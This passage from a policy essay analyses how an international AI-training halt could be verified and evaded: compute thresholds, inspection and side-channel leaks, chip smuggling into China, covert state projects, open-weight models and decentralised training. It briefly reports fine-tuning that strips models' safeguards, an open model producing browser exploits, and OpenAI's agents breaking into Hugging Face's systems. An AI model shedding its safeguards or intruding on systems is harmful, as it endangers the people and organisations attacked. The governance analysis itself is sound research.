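Inspectors can also check how long a training run took and how much electricity it used. On MIRI's assumptions, 1,000 H100s finish a 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP run in about 28 hours and would need nearly 12 days to reach the illegal level. If a company said it had finished after 28 hours but the chips drew full power for another ten days, it would have to explain what they were doing. To hide the extra running time, it would have to falsify both the power readings and the network record so that they agreed.

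At sites that aren't supposed to train anything, inspectors could slow the connections. In a standard training run, groups of chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, a single exchange over a link of 10 megabytes a second would take more than a day, while text answers would pass through easily. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange less data, which would make slow connections less of an obstacle, but MIRI's research restrictions would cover that work.

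### What already exists?

Governments could do the first half of these checks now. They know how to find large data centres, audit sales records and station inspectors at a factory or a site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already operates over 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify AI agreements but expects some activities to be much harder to cover, notably mobile AI devices in weapons. These devices are a smaller problem for a halt because they run models trained elsewhere.

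Checking how chips are being used is less advanced, and many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet. People on site can make up for some of this. If inspectors couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, Scher and colleagues would have its owner switch it off, and someone would check that it stayed off. A government could therefore start enforcing a halt before the better tools are ready, but it would lose the use of some chips in the meantime.

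The missing equipment doesn't look expensive. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system that engineers could add to existing hardware and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* estimates that developing a demonstration version of the network recorder would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Neither estimate covers installing and guarding the equipment in every large data centre in the world. The MIRI system would also work only if guards and inspectors could prevent tampering.

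Inspection could also leak secrets. An isolated cluster for rerunning computations might send information out through small changes in its power use or radio emissions, for example. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* finds that the cost of components would not prevent such leaks from being blocked. Good isolation would probably add less than 1% to the cost of a data centre and limit leaks to about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a spy would need about 250 years to copy a trillion-parameter model, but only half a minute to send a page describing a new training method. Plan A partly avoids this problem by making companies publish their methods, while MIRI's treaty would have to keep them secret.

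Other parts are further behind. Inspectors might want to wipe a server's memory regularly so that it can't accumulate the results of secret training. In an initial test, the engineering company Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack of servers and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Inspectors also can't easily be sure that nobody altered a chip during manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* reviews the available defences and finds that none is enough on its own, so inspectors would have to combine several and concentrate on the most important chips.

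Secure controls inside the chips would allow remote monitoring with fewer inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after that estimate. Companies could then need another one to four years to make new chips or modify old ones.

Alexander's estimate of one or two years for Plan A's tools is plausible for devices that engineers attach from outside, but it counts from when the work begins, and much of it hasn't begun. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the project's own assessment many essential systems don't exist, and that core work on physical inspection, protection against leaks and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or is behind schedule. If governments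 wait for a crisis before paying for this work, they will spend the first year or two of a halt relying on people at the gates and on switched-off chips.

Friedman also objects that the plan isn't "trustless", since each government would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. That is correct, but it applies to every arms control treaty. A more useful test is whether one government could cheat on a large scale without the other's inspectors noticing. Independent records of chips, power and network traffic make that much harder at declared sites, but they do nothing about undeclared chips.

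### When the limits have to fall

As methods improve, any fixed compute limit allows more capable models. Under MIRI's treaty, the technical body could lower the limits. Its director-general could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. That is fast enough to keep up with steady progress, because even if methods improved tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall only about 17% in thirty days. A veto is a bigger danger, because each cut further restricts people who have been obeying the rules, and either government could decide that its industry had given up enough.

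The technical body would also have to know how fast methods were improving. It would test how capable models had become among those that developers train with permission, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But those developers are allowed to use only approved methods, so the tests would show progress with those methods and could miss the discovery that a holdout was using.

The treaty's two main limits are on training and on unmonitored chips, and officials could lower the first much further than the second. Cutting the training limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is easy to enforce at monitored sites because inspectors are already there, and officials could keep cutting until no training was legal. Scher and colleagues set the limit on unmonitored chips at 16, partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible, and they suggest eight as a possible revision.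 At a threefold yearly rate of progress, halving the limit would offset less than eight months.

The table assumes, as before, that training a dangerous system would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today. The second column gives the time until developers could train such a system under the present ceiling if officials never lowered it. The last two columns show how soon officials would have to reduce the 16-chip limit to one H100, and then to an ordinary consumer PC, to keep the original safety margin.

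| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until a dangerous run fits under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Years until limit is one H100 | Years until limit is one consumer PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 17.0 | 6.8 | 9.5–12.5 |
| 3× | 6.3 | 2.5 | 3.5–4.6 |
| 10× | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.7–2.2 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.9–1.2 |

Officials could let the original margin shrink by leaving the limit at 16 chips and accepting more risk each year. On the earlier assumptions and at the threefold rate, a dangerous system would fit on 16 chips after about eight years. But officials can't keep both a constant margin and a limit they can enforce unless research restrictions slow that rate a lot.

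Plan A has no fixed ceiling on training compute to revise. Its weak point is the chips that inspectors miss, which become more useful every year. If a hidden project has a fraction $h$ of the compute behind the most capable legal model, and the legal developers stop there, the project can match that model after

$$\frac{\ln(1/h)}{\ln r}$$

years, where $r$ is the yearly fall in the compute required. For $h = 1.5\%$, that is 3.8 years at the threefold rate and 10.4 years at 1.5-fold. If monitored computing power first grew tenfold while the hidden stock stayed the same, the figures would rise to 5.9 and 16 years. This is one advantage of Plan A's building programme. A hidden project can copy a better method, but it can't copy a data centre. Matching the legal frontier isn't the same as reaching superintelligence, and a secret project would face other obstacles, but the sum shows how strongly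 Plan A depends on slow algorithmic progress.

Publishing all frontier research seems to work against that. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers who communicate freely will probably find and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, whatever happens to the giant data centres. The critic wanted governments to restrict such knowledge to people with security clearance. A defender replied that this overstated the problem, because the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The two governments would see all the research and could agree to ban a line of work they disliked.

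Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results to themselves, both governments would still learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could run it without telling the other. Secrecy would therefore help against small groups and countries outside the agreement, but much less against the two states with the most hidden chips. Publishing a method gives it to everyone, so a ban has to come before the discovery. MIRI's treaty is better designed on this point because it restricts the research itself.

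Under Plan A*, a variant proposed in the same discussion, governments would tightly restrict the supply of chips instead of building many more. They would expect algorithms to keep improving, but more slowly. The participant who proposed it thought this might provide 15 to 30 years on its own in many cases. Evidence that many improvements need large experiments gives the idea some support, but is too weak to confirm a figure of this size. Fewer chips would also leave less to destroy if the agreement failed. Mutually Assured Compute Destruction could undo the growth in hardware, but everyone would still know the better methods, so a new race would require less compute than the last one.

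Both plans have a point at which they stop working. Alexander thinks agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines. MIRI's 16-chip limit allows about that much hardware. If training a dangerous system takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year until 2040, 16 H100s could then train one in about nine hours. They would need a full year in 2040 if the requirement fell by an average of about 1.8-fold a year instead. For them to still need a year after a thirty-year halt, the fall would have to average about 1.3-fold. Plan A can tolerate faster progress because it is meant to finish sooner, while MIRI's treaty needs much slower progress and includes stronger measures to achieve it.

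## Could a state build a secret project large enough to matter?

To gain from a covert project, a state has to keep it hidden long enough to get results. Extra chips speed up the work, but they need more power, larger buildings and more staff, which gives outsiders more chances to notice. A state could probably hide a hundred chips indefinitely but would struggle to hide a million, so the project's chances depend largely on how many it needs.

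### How many chips are enough?

On the assumptions used earlier for a holdout with 16 chips, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training in a year. Suppose a system takes $C$ FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year. A state that starts after $t$ years and wants to finish within one year then needs

$$N = \frac{C}{1.26 \times 10^{22} \times r^t}$$

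Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the level assumed earlier for a dangerous system, takes about 79,000 H100-equivalents today. The table shows how this number shrinks as algorithms improve.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Chips needed today | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 79,000 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 1,400 |
| 3× | 79,000 | 2,900 | 330 | 1 |
| 10× | 79,000 | 79 | under 1 | under 1 |

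If the dangerous system takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, every figure is ten times higher. The faster chip speed that MIRI assumes would cut the figures by about 60%. The table, like the earlier calculation, excludes experiments and failed runs, so a real project would need considerably more.

Some training runs are far too large to hide. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the US government could complete a run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peak. That run would use 16 million H100s for a year. The whole world has the equivalent of about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If superintelligence needs a run of that size, no state can build it in secret until algorithms improve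 a lot.

### What can China buy, smuggle or make?

A state can get hidden chips by diverting imports or by making its own. Astral Codex Ten points out that all the companies that design AI chips and the factories that make them are in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of the two. Most of the evidence about diversion concerns China, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to it since October 2022. The smuggling trade shows roughly how many chips a determined buyer can get when a government is trying to prevent it.

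The best-known early estimate comes from the think tank CNAS. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. The figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from cases reported by six news outlets. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers this data patchy and probably unreliable.

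The trade then grew. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up for undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each one seems to sell, giving a median of 700,000.

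Epoch AI's figure for 2024, about 170,000 chips, is close to the earlier one, but both calculations use some of the same cases, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. Two cases account for most of the documented total, and neither has been proved in court. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China.

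Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is more than three times the 79,000 chips in the table. But smuggled chips are hidden only from the United States. Chinese companies and universities buy them for their own use, so the Chinese government would have to take them from its own industry to supply a secret project.

China's industry doesn't have many chips to spare. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's computing power, the total at the end of 2025 was about two million. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would use 4% of that for a year, which a government might manage without much disruption. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would use 40%, and foreign analysts would probably notice if Chinese AI companies suddenly lost that much capacity.

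Domestic production adds less than the size of China's electronics industry might suggest. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts a year's output of Huawei's newest chips at less than 1% of what its American competitors produce. The second figure is lower partly because it leaves out Huawei's older chips and compares Huawei with more than one American company.

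The main limit on Huawei's output is currently a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips do less computing with the same amount of memory.

Chinese data centres are small by American standards too. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its capacity at roughly 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly enough for a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in a year.

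Other Chinese companies have larger plans. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At the conversion rate Epoch AI uses for the same chips at Horinger, that would be about 78,000 H100-equivalents. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site for Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Z.ai reportedly runs several clusters of 10,000 chips, which would use only a small part of a gigawatt, so estimates of a site's computing power based on its power supply can be far too high.

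None of these sites is secret, and inspectors would be inside them under either MIRI's treaty or Plan A. They show that China could equip a project of the necessary size, at least if 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is enough, but they don't show whether it could hide one.

### How do hidden data centres come to light?

Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn without entering a building. Workbegan clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's analysts used satellite images to tell when each building was structurally complete, and they judged that the first was running by June 2025 because the fans on its cooling towers were moving. They also noticed cars parked in front of another building. They estimated the number of chips from the cooling equipment, company statements and what Huawei could supply. Anyone watching from the start would have had 20 months' warning before the first building opened.

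But nobody was trying to hide Horinger. The land clearing began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced when a later building had passed its completion checks. A state that wanted secrecy would publish nothing and make some effort to disguise the site. The case shows that analysts can measure a large data centre once they know where to look, but finding one is harder.

Power use helps reveal large sites but is much less useful for finding small ones. Horinger's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 10,000 chips that the table lists after five years of a 1.5-fold yearly fall would draw about 21 megawatts. The 330 chips it lists for a threefold yearly fall would draw 0.7 megawatts, as much as many ordinary buildings use.

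Investigators can also trace chip purchases, often without knowing where the chips ended up. In one case in Epoch AI's database, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the other 50,000 or so went to China. Under a halt agreement, though, a gap that large would be a reason to demand an explanation.

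Using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, the non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months, and traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. The largest smuggling cases involve billions of dollars, so public records alone evidently miss most of the trade. Governments can do more than researchers. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments already under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

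People are harder to control than purchases. Suppose a project employs $n$ people who know what it is for, and each has a chance $q$ of revealing it in a given year, whether as a whistleblower, a defector or a careless talker. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each of 500 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 39%. With 50 people, it is 5%. Nobody knows the real value of $q$, the yearly chance that any one person leaks, and a harsh enough state could lower it. Automating the research would reduce $n$, the number of people involved.

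Published estimates of the chance of detection are rare and rest largely on judgement. To scale up the documented smuggling cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of diverted chips becomes publicly known. Its median guess was 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This share also overstates how well enforcers stop smuggling, because investigators who catch a smuggler in 2026 can uncover shipments from 2024 that have already arrived.

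However, these rates reflect a fairly weak enforcement effort. CNAS reports that the profits from three smuggling cases were probably more than double the yearly enforcement budget of the US agency in charge of export controls. A government that thought its survival was at stake would spend more. It would also need a better estimate of how much computing power its rival has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China is using its computing power without first knowing how much it has, and expresses hope that officials keep a credible count in secret. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for sixteen 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training runs in a year.

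### Would a covert project win under Plan A?

The AI Futures Project has estimated, for its own scenario, how much AI computing power China could get without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both governments are competent. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The 1.5% that Alexander expects inspectors to miss is therefore at the pessimistic end. The estimate is quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post in which a member of the team lists open questions.

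The smuggling record suggests that the AI Futures Project's estimate may be too optimistic about enforcement. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about 360,000 H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025 without appearing in any public allegation. That is almost 2% of the world's total, above the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The comparison is loose, because those chips arrived over about two years and American intelligence may know about many of them. But the AI Futures Project's figure depends on American enforcement becoming much better than it has been.

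In the scenario's covert-project branch, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project concludes that the secret project has less than a 10% chance of victory and so isn't worth attempting. Someone speaking for the team gave a similar figure in a discussion of *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, where the chance of building an AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected and before 2040, was around 10%. The project would face three obstacles:

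- It would have to stay hidden for years.
- It couldn't easily use the expert-level AIs that are legal under Plan A, because monitors check what people use them for.
- It would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

The first obstacle becomes more serious the longer the other two delay the project. Suppose other governments have a 20% chance each year of discovering it. It then has a 51% chance of going undiscovered for three years, but only an 11% chance for ten. If it also has an even chance of finishing the work in that time, its overall chance of success is 26% over three years and 5% over ten. These numbers are invented, but they show that an estimate below 10% depends heavily on the project being slow.

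One reader doubted that a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since the deal begins when superintelligence is only about a year away and the legal companies publish their methods. The team answered that computing power drives progress and the secret project has very little of it. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with a thirtieth as much as a leading company would need thirty years to do what that company does in one. Published methods would shorten that considerably, so an estimate of about a decade is not absurd.

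Still, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the project could finish a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training run in about two months and a 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP run in about nineteen. If it already knew how to build a dangerous system of that size, its limited supply of chips would hardly slow it down. The estimate therefore assumes either that a dangerous system needs a much larger run or that working out how to build one takes years of large experiments. The evidence that some important improvements appear only at scale gives this assumption some support.

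A new approach that needed far less computing power would undermine this argument, whether the secret project discovered it or read about it in research published by a company operating legally. When a reader suggested that the project might build something modelled on the human brain, the team replied that people have long thought about such designs without success, so a sudden breakthrough on modest hardware is unlikely. That record is a reasonable base rate, but it comes from a period before AI did much research.

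Hardware also wears out. One participant in the debate believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year project would have to replace its entire stock at least once while inspectors watched the factories. The same participant thinks espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose a covert project, but that estimate was for a different plan, in which governments dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments that took the danger seriously enough to do that would presumably also spend more on spying.

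*Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The team is clearer about timing, and considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated much of AI research. It expects that by 2040 better tools, such as reliable lie detectors, will make governments confident that no covert project exists. It also thinks the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or weakening badly before then, which makes the deal's open failure a much larger risk than a successful covert project.

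### Cheating without expecting to win

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would agree to Plan A because it slows the United States, and would run a secret project on the side. The reader thinks this is much more likely than 10%, because China would gain from the slowdown even if the project failed.

The objection partly mixes up two probabilities. The 10% figure is the chance that a covert project succeeds, and the chance that a government tries one could easily be higher. But the reader is right that a government may have goals other than outright victory, so a low chance of success doesn't show that nobody will cheat.

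The particular gain that the reader describes, however, comes from the deal and not from the secret project. China would slow the United States just as much by joining and complying. Cheating puts that benefit at risk, because the United States could leave the deal and speed up again if it found out. Let $p$ be the chance that the project succeeds, $V$ the value of success, $d$ the chance of discovery and $L$ what the state would lose if the deal collapsed. Ignoring the cost of the project, cheating pays only if

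$$pV > dL.$$

If $p$ is 10% and $d$ is 70%, success has to be worth seven times as much as the deal for cheating to be worthwhile. The more China values slower American AI development, the larger $L$ becomes and the less attractive cheating looks.

That may not deter a government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world, because it might well value success more than seven times as much as the deal. It might also start a secret project as insurance. If it believes, as the AI Futures Project does, that the deal has an even chance of failing within about ten years, it will not want to start from nothing when the race resumes. This motive doesn't require any hope of winning in secret, and it would be stronger if each side suspected the other of having a project.

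Some people are less worried, because governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would also fear what their own secret project might build. Others reply that each government would still gain an advantage by going slightly past the agreed limit. Fear makes the most reckless projects less likely, but if both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would set a lower limit and then be tempted to go slightly past that one.

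The United States would face the same temptation and has far more chips to hide. One per cent of the world's stock was about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it would be two million in the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2029. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, a rival to Nvidia's chips, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So even if inspectors keep finding the same percentage of chips, the ones they miss would support a larger project with each year that a deal is delayed.

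For now, hardly any state other than the United States and China could gather 100,000 chips in secret. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a few hundred chips would be enough in five years, on the table's assumptions. Dozens of governments could buy and hide that many, and so could a wealthy company or a well-funded private group.

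## Can small groups and users of open-weight models be stopped?

Stopping private groups means finding many small targets rather than one large one like a secret state project. If a thousand groups try to do something forbidden and police stop 99% of them, ten still succeed, and none of those ten needs a power line that shows up in satellite images. Governments have some advantages, because a private group has no army and its members can go to prison. A small group also has so little compute that it probably couldn't build anything dangerous by itself for years. But if a company has published the weights of a model that cost $100 million to train, the group can start from that model. A later law couldn't recall the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

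How much chip controls can limit such a group depends on whether it wants only to run the model, to fine-tune it (train it a little further), or to train a stronger one.

### Running, fine-tuning and training

Running a model takes the least hardware. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the largest open-weight model by far is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 is slightly too large to fit. DeepSeek-V4, at a little over half the size, would fit easily.

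People without a computing cluster can run a large model together or use a small one. BigScience's *Petals* software splits a model among many people's computers. It works with models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but even a 70-billion-parameter model produces at most six tokens (word fragments) a second. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

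Chip controls can't prevent someone from running a published model, but they limit how many copies a group can run at once. A group needs only one copy to get advice on making a weapon. To automate AI research, it would want a large number of copies, plus chips for experiments, and registers and inspections can keep those chips away from it.

Fine-tuning is nearly as hard to prevent. It can remove a model's trained-in safeguards and make the model more capable. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai built its August 2026 model on the same base as the previous version and attributes every gain to further training. This is evidence of how much a finished model can still improve, but not of what hobbyists can do, because Z.ai has far more chips than a small group. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would reach its treaty's cap on further training in about ten weeks,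 and no inspector would be there to notice if they exceeded it.

Chip controls work much better against training a new model from scratch. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, shows what a well-supported group outside the big companies can do. In August 2026 it started training a 535-billion-parameter model on 11 racks of Nvidia chips, a three-month run of about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Those racks hold 792 chips, equal to roughly 1,800 H100s, or more than a hundred times the unmonitored limit. Even so, the run needs only about 0.5% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. A government could have stopped the project by speaking to one donor, because the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife gave it the computing power, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535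 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains.

### How far behind are open models?

Any small group can have at least the capabilities of the best open-weight models. Using an index that combines many benchmark scores, Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The difference in capability was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

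Other estimates of the lag are somewhat higher. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills and found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. CAISI, its US counterpart, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

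*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models towards a public test, even unintentionally.

If every developer had stopped at the beginning of December 2026, people could have kept using open-weight models about as good as the best closed models were at some point between February and August. Such models can already do some harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser, before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop such attacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four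 months ago* points out that users can easily bypass safeguards when nobody controls access, so stronger ones might not have helped much.

If governments waited for a company to build a dangerous closed model before acting, they would probably have roughly four to ten months before somebody published a similarly capable open model. In July 2026, Scott Alexander expected open models to match Anthropic's Mythos within six to twelve months. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of the danger. The lag between closed and open models might grow if leading companies withheld their models, because followers could no longer distil them, but nobody has measured by how much.

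### Stopping the next release

Although many people can use a frontier open-weight model, very few organisations can make one, and most of those are Chinese technology companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and leave existing copies alone. The ban would apply to the companies that train the models, so nobody would search home computers. Alexander describes the future of open weights as depending on a few of the Chinese companies continuing to spend billions of dollars on something they give away.

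That is probably the most effective measure available against small groups, but 2030 is late. If the best closed models became dangerous in early 2029, an equivalent open model could appear by the end of that year, before the ban took effect. The date makes sense only if all the models that companies publish before then are safe no matter who uses them.

Governments have found even milder steps difficult. When the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing this. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had not, Techdirt's Mike Masnick reports. The White House later introduced a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

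Supporters of open models reasonably argue that defenders need them too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied that attackers adapt much faster than institutions such as hospitals. Either of them could be right about hacking. The defence argument is much weaker for a model that could substantially help someone build superintelligence, because fixing software bugs offers no protection against that.

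Plan A's rule that companies publish their methods is meant partly as a substitute for open weights, since anyone with enough compute could then train a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. This would help prevent any one company from becoming too powerful, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the number of projects capable of a dangerously fast breakout would keep growing through the 2030s. A small group would gain less from published methods than from published weights, since it would still need the chips to train a model, but the methods would become more useful to it each year as training became cheaper.

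### Training over the internet

A group that cannot gather enough chips in one place might try to link many small sites, but home internet connections are far too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years without special techniques.

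Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then send the others a compressed summary of the changes. This reduces traffic enormously, but the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. Epoch AI estimates that a run spread across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as the same run in one data centre. It still thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, and that getting the chips is the harder problem.

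The largest published decentralised training run is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train over ordinary internet connections. It took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Alexander gave the same share in July 2026 for the largest decentralised run so far. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) compares the result to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

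About 20 participants trained Covenant-72B in a decentralised run, each using eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every participant would have had to register under MIRI's treaty. A run by Pluralis, with 330 contributing machines, was closer to the thousands of home computers that the word "decentralised" can suggest. The machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, which works out at about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, around a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total.

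According to Epoch AI, the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs has recently grown fivefold a year. At those rates decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. Folding@home, a protein simulation project and the largest volunteer computing project in history, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network is a more worrying comparison. Its participants have spent around $30 billion on equipment, and the same money would buy enough AI hardware to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

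Under a halt, however, small groups wouldn't have to catch a moving frontier. If the largest legal and illegal runs stayed at their current size and decentralised training kept growing 20-fold a year, it would close a thousandfold gap in 2.3 years. It could grow that fast only if participants could keep buying data-centre chips, and a working chip register would prevent most of those purchases. Rahman, who works at MIRI, argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that a limit on cluster size would not be enough by itself, but thinks that chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make decentralised runs detectable again.

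A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, as assumed earlier, an illegal run with 1,000 knowing participants would have a 63% chance of leaking within a year.

### Phones and laptops

A chip register couldn't cover the world's phones and laptops without becoming a very different kind of system. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would take about 5–10% of all phones and computers. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might barely be able to enlist that many, but not in secret.

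The estimate holds only for today's training methods. The table shows how the number of devices falls as methods improve, assuming the world has seven billion phones and computers and the target stays at the level of today's frontier models.

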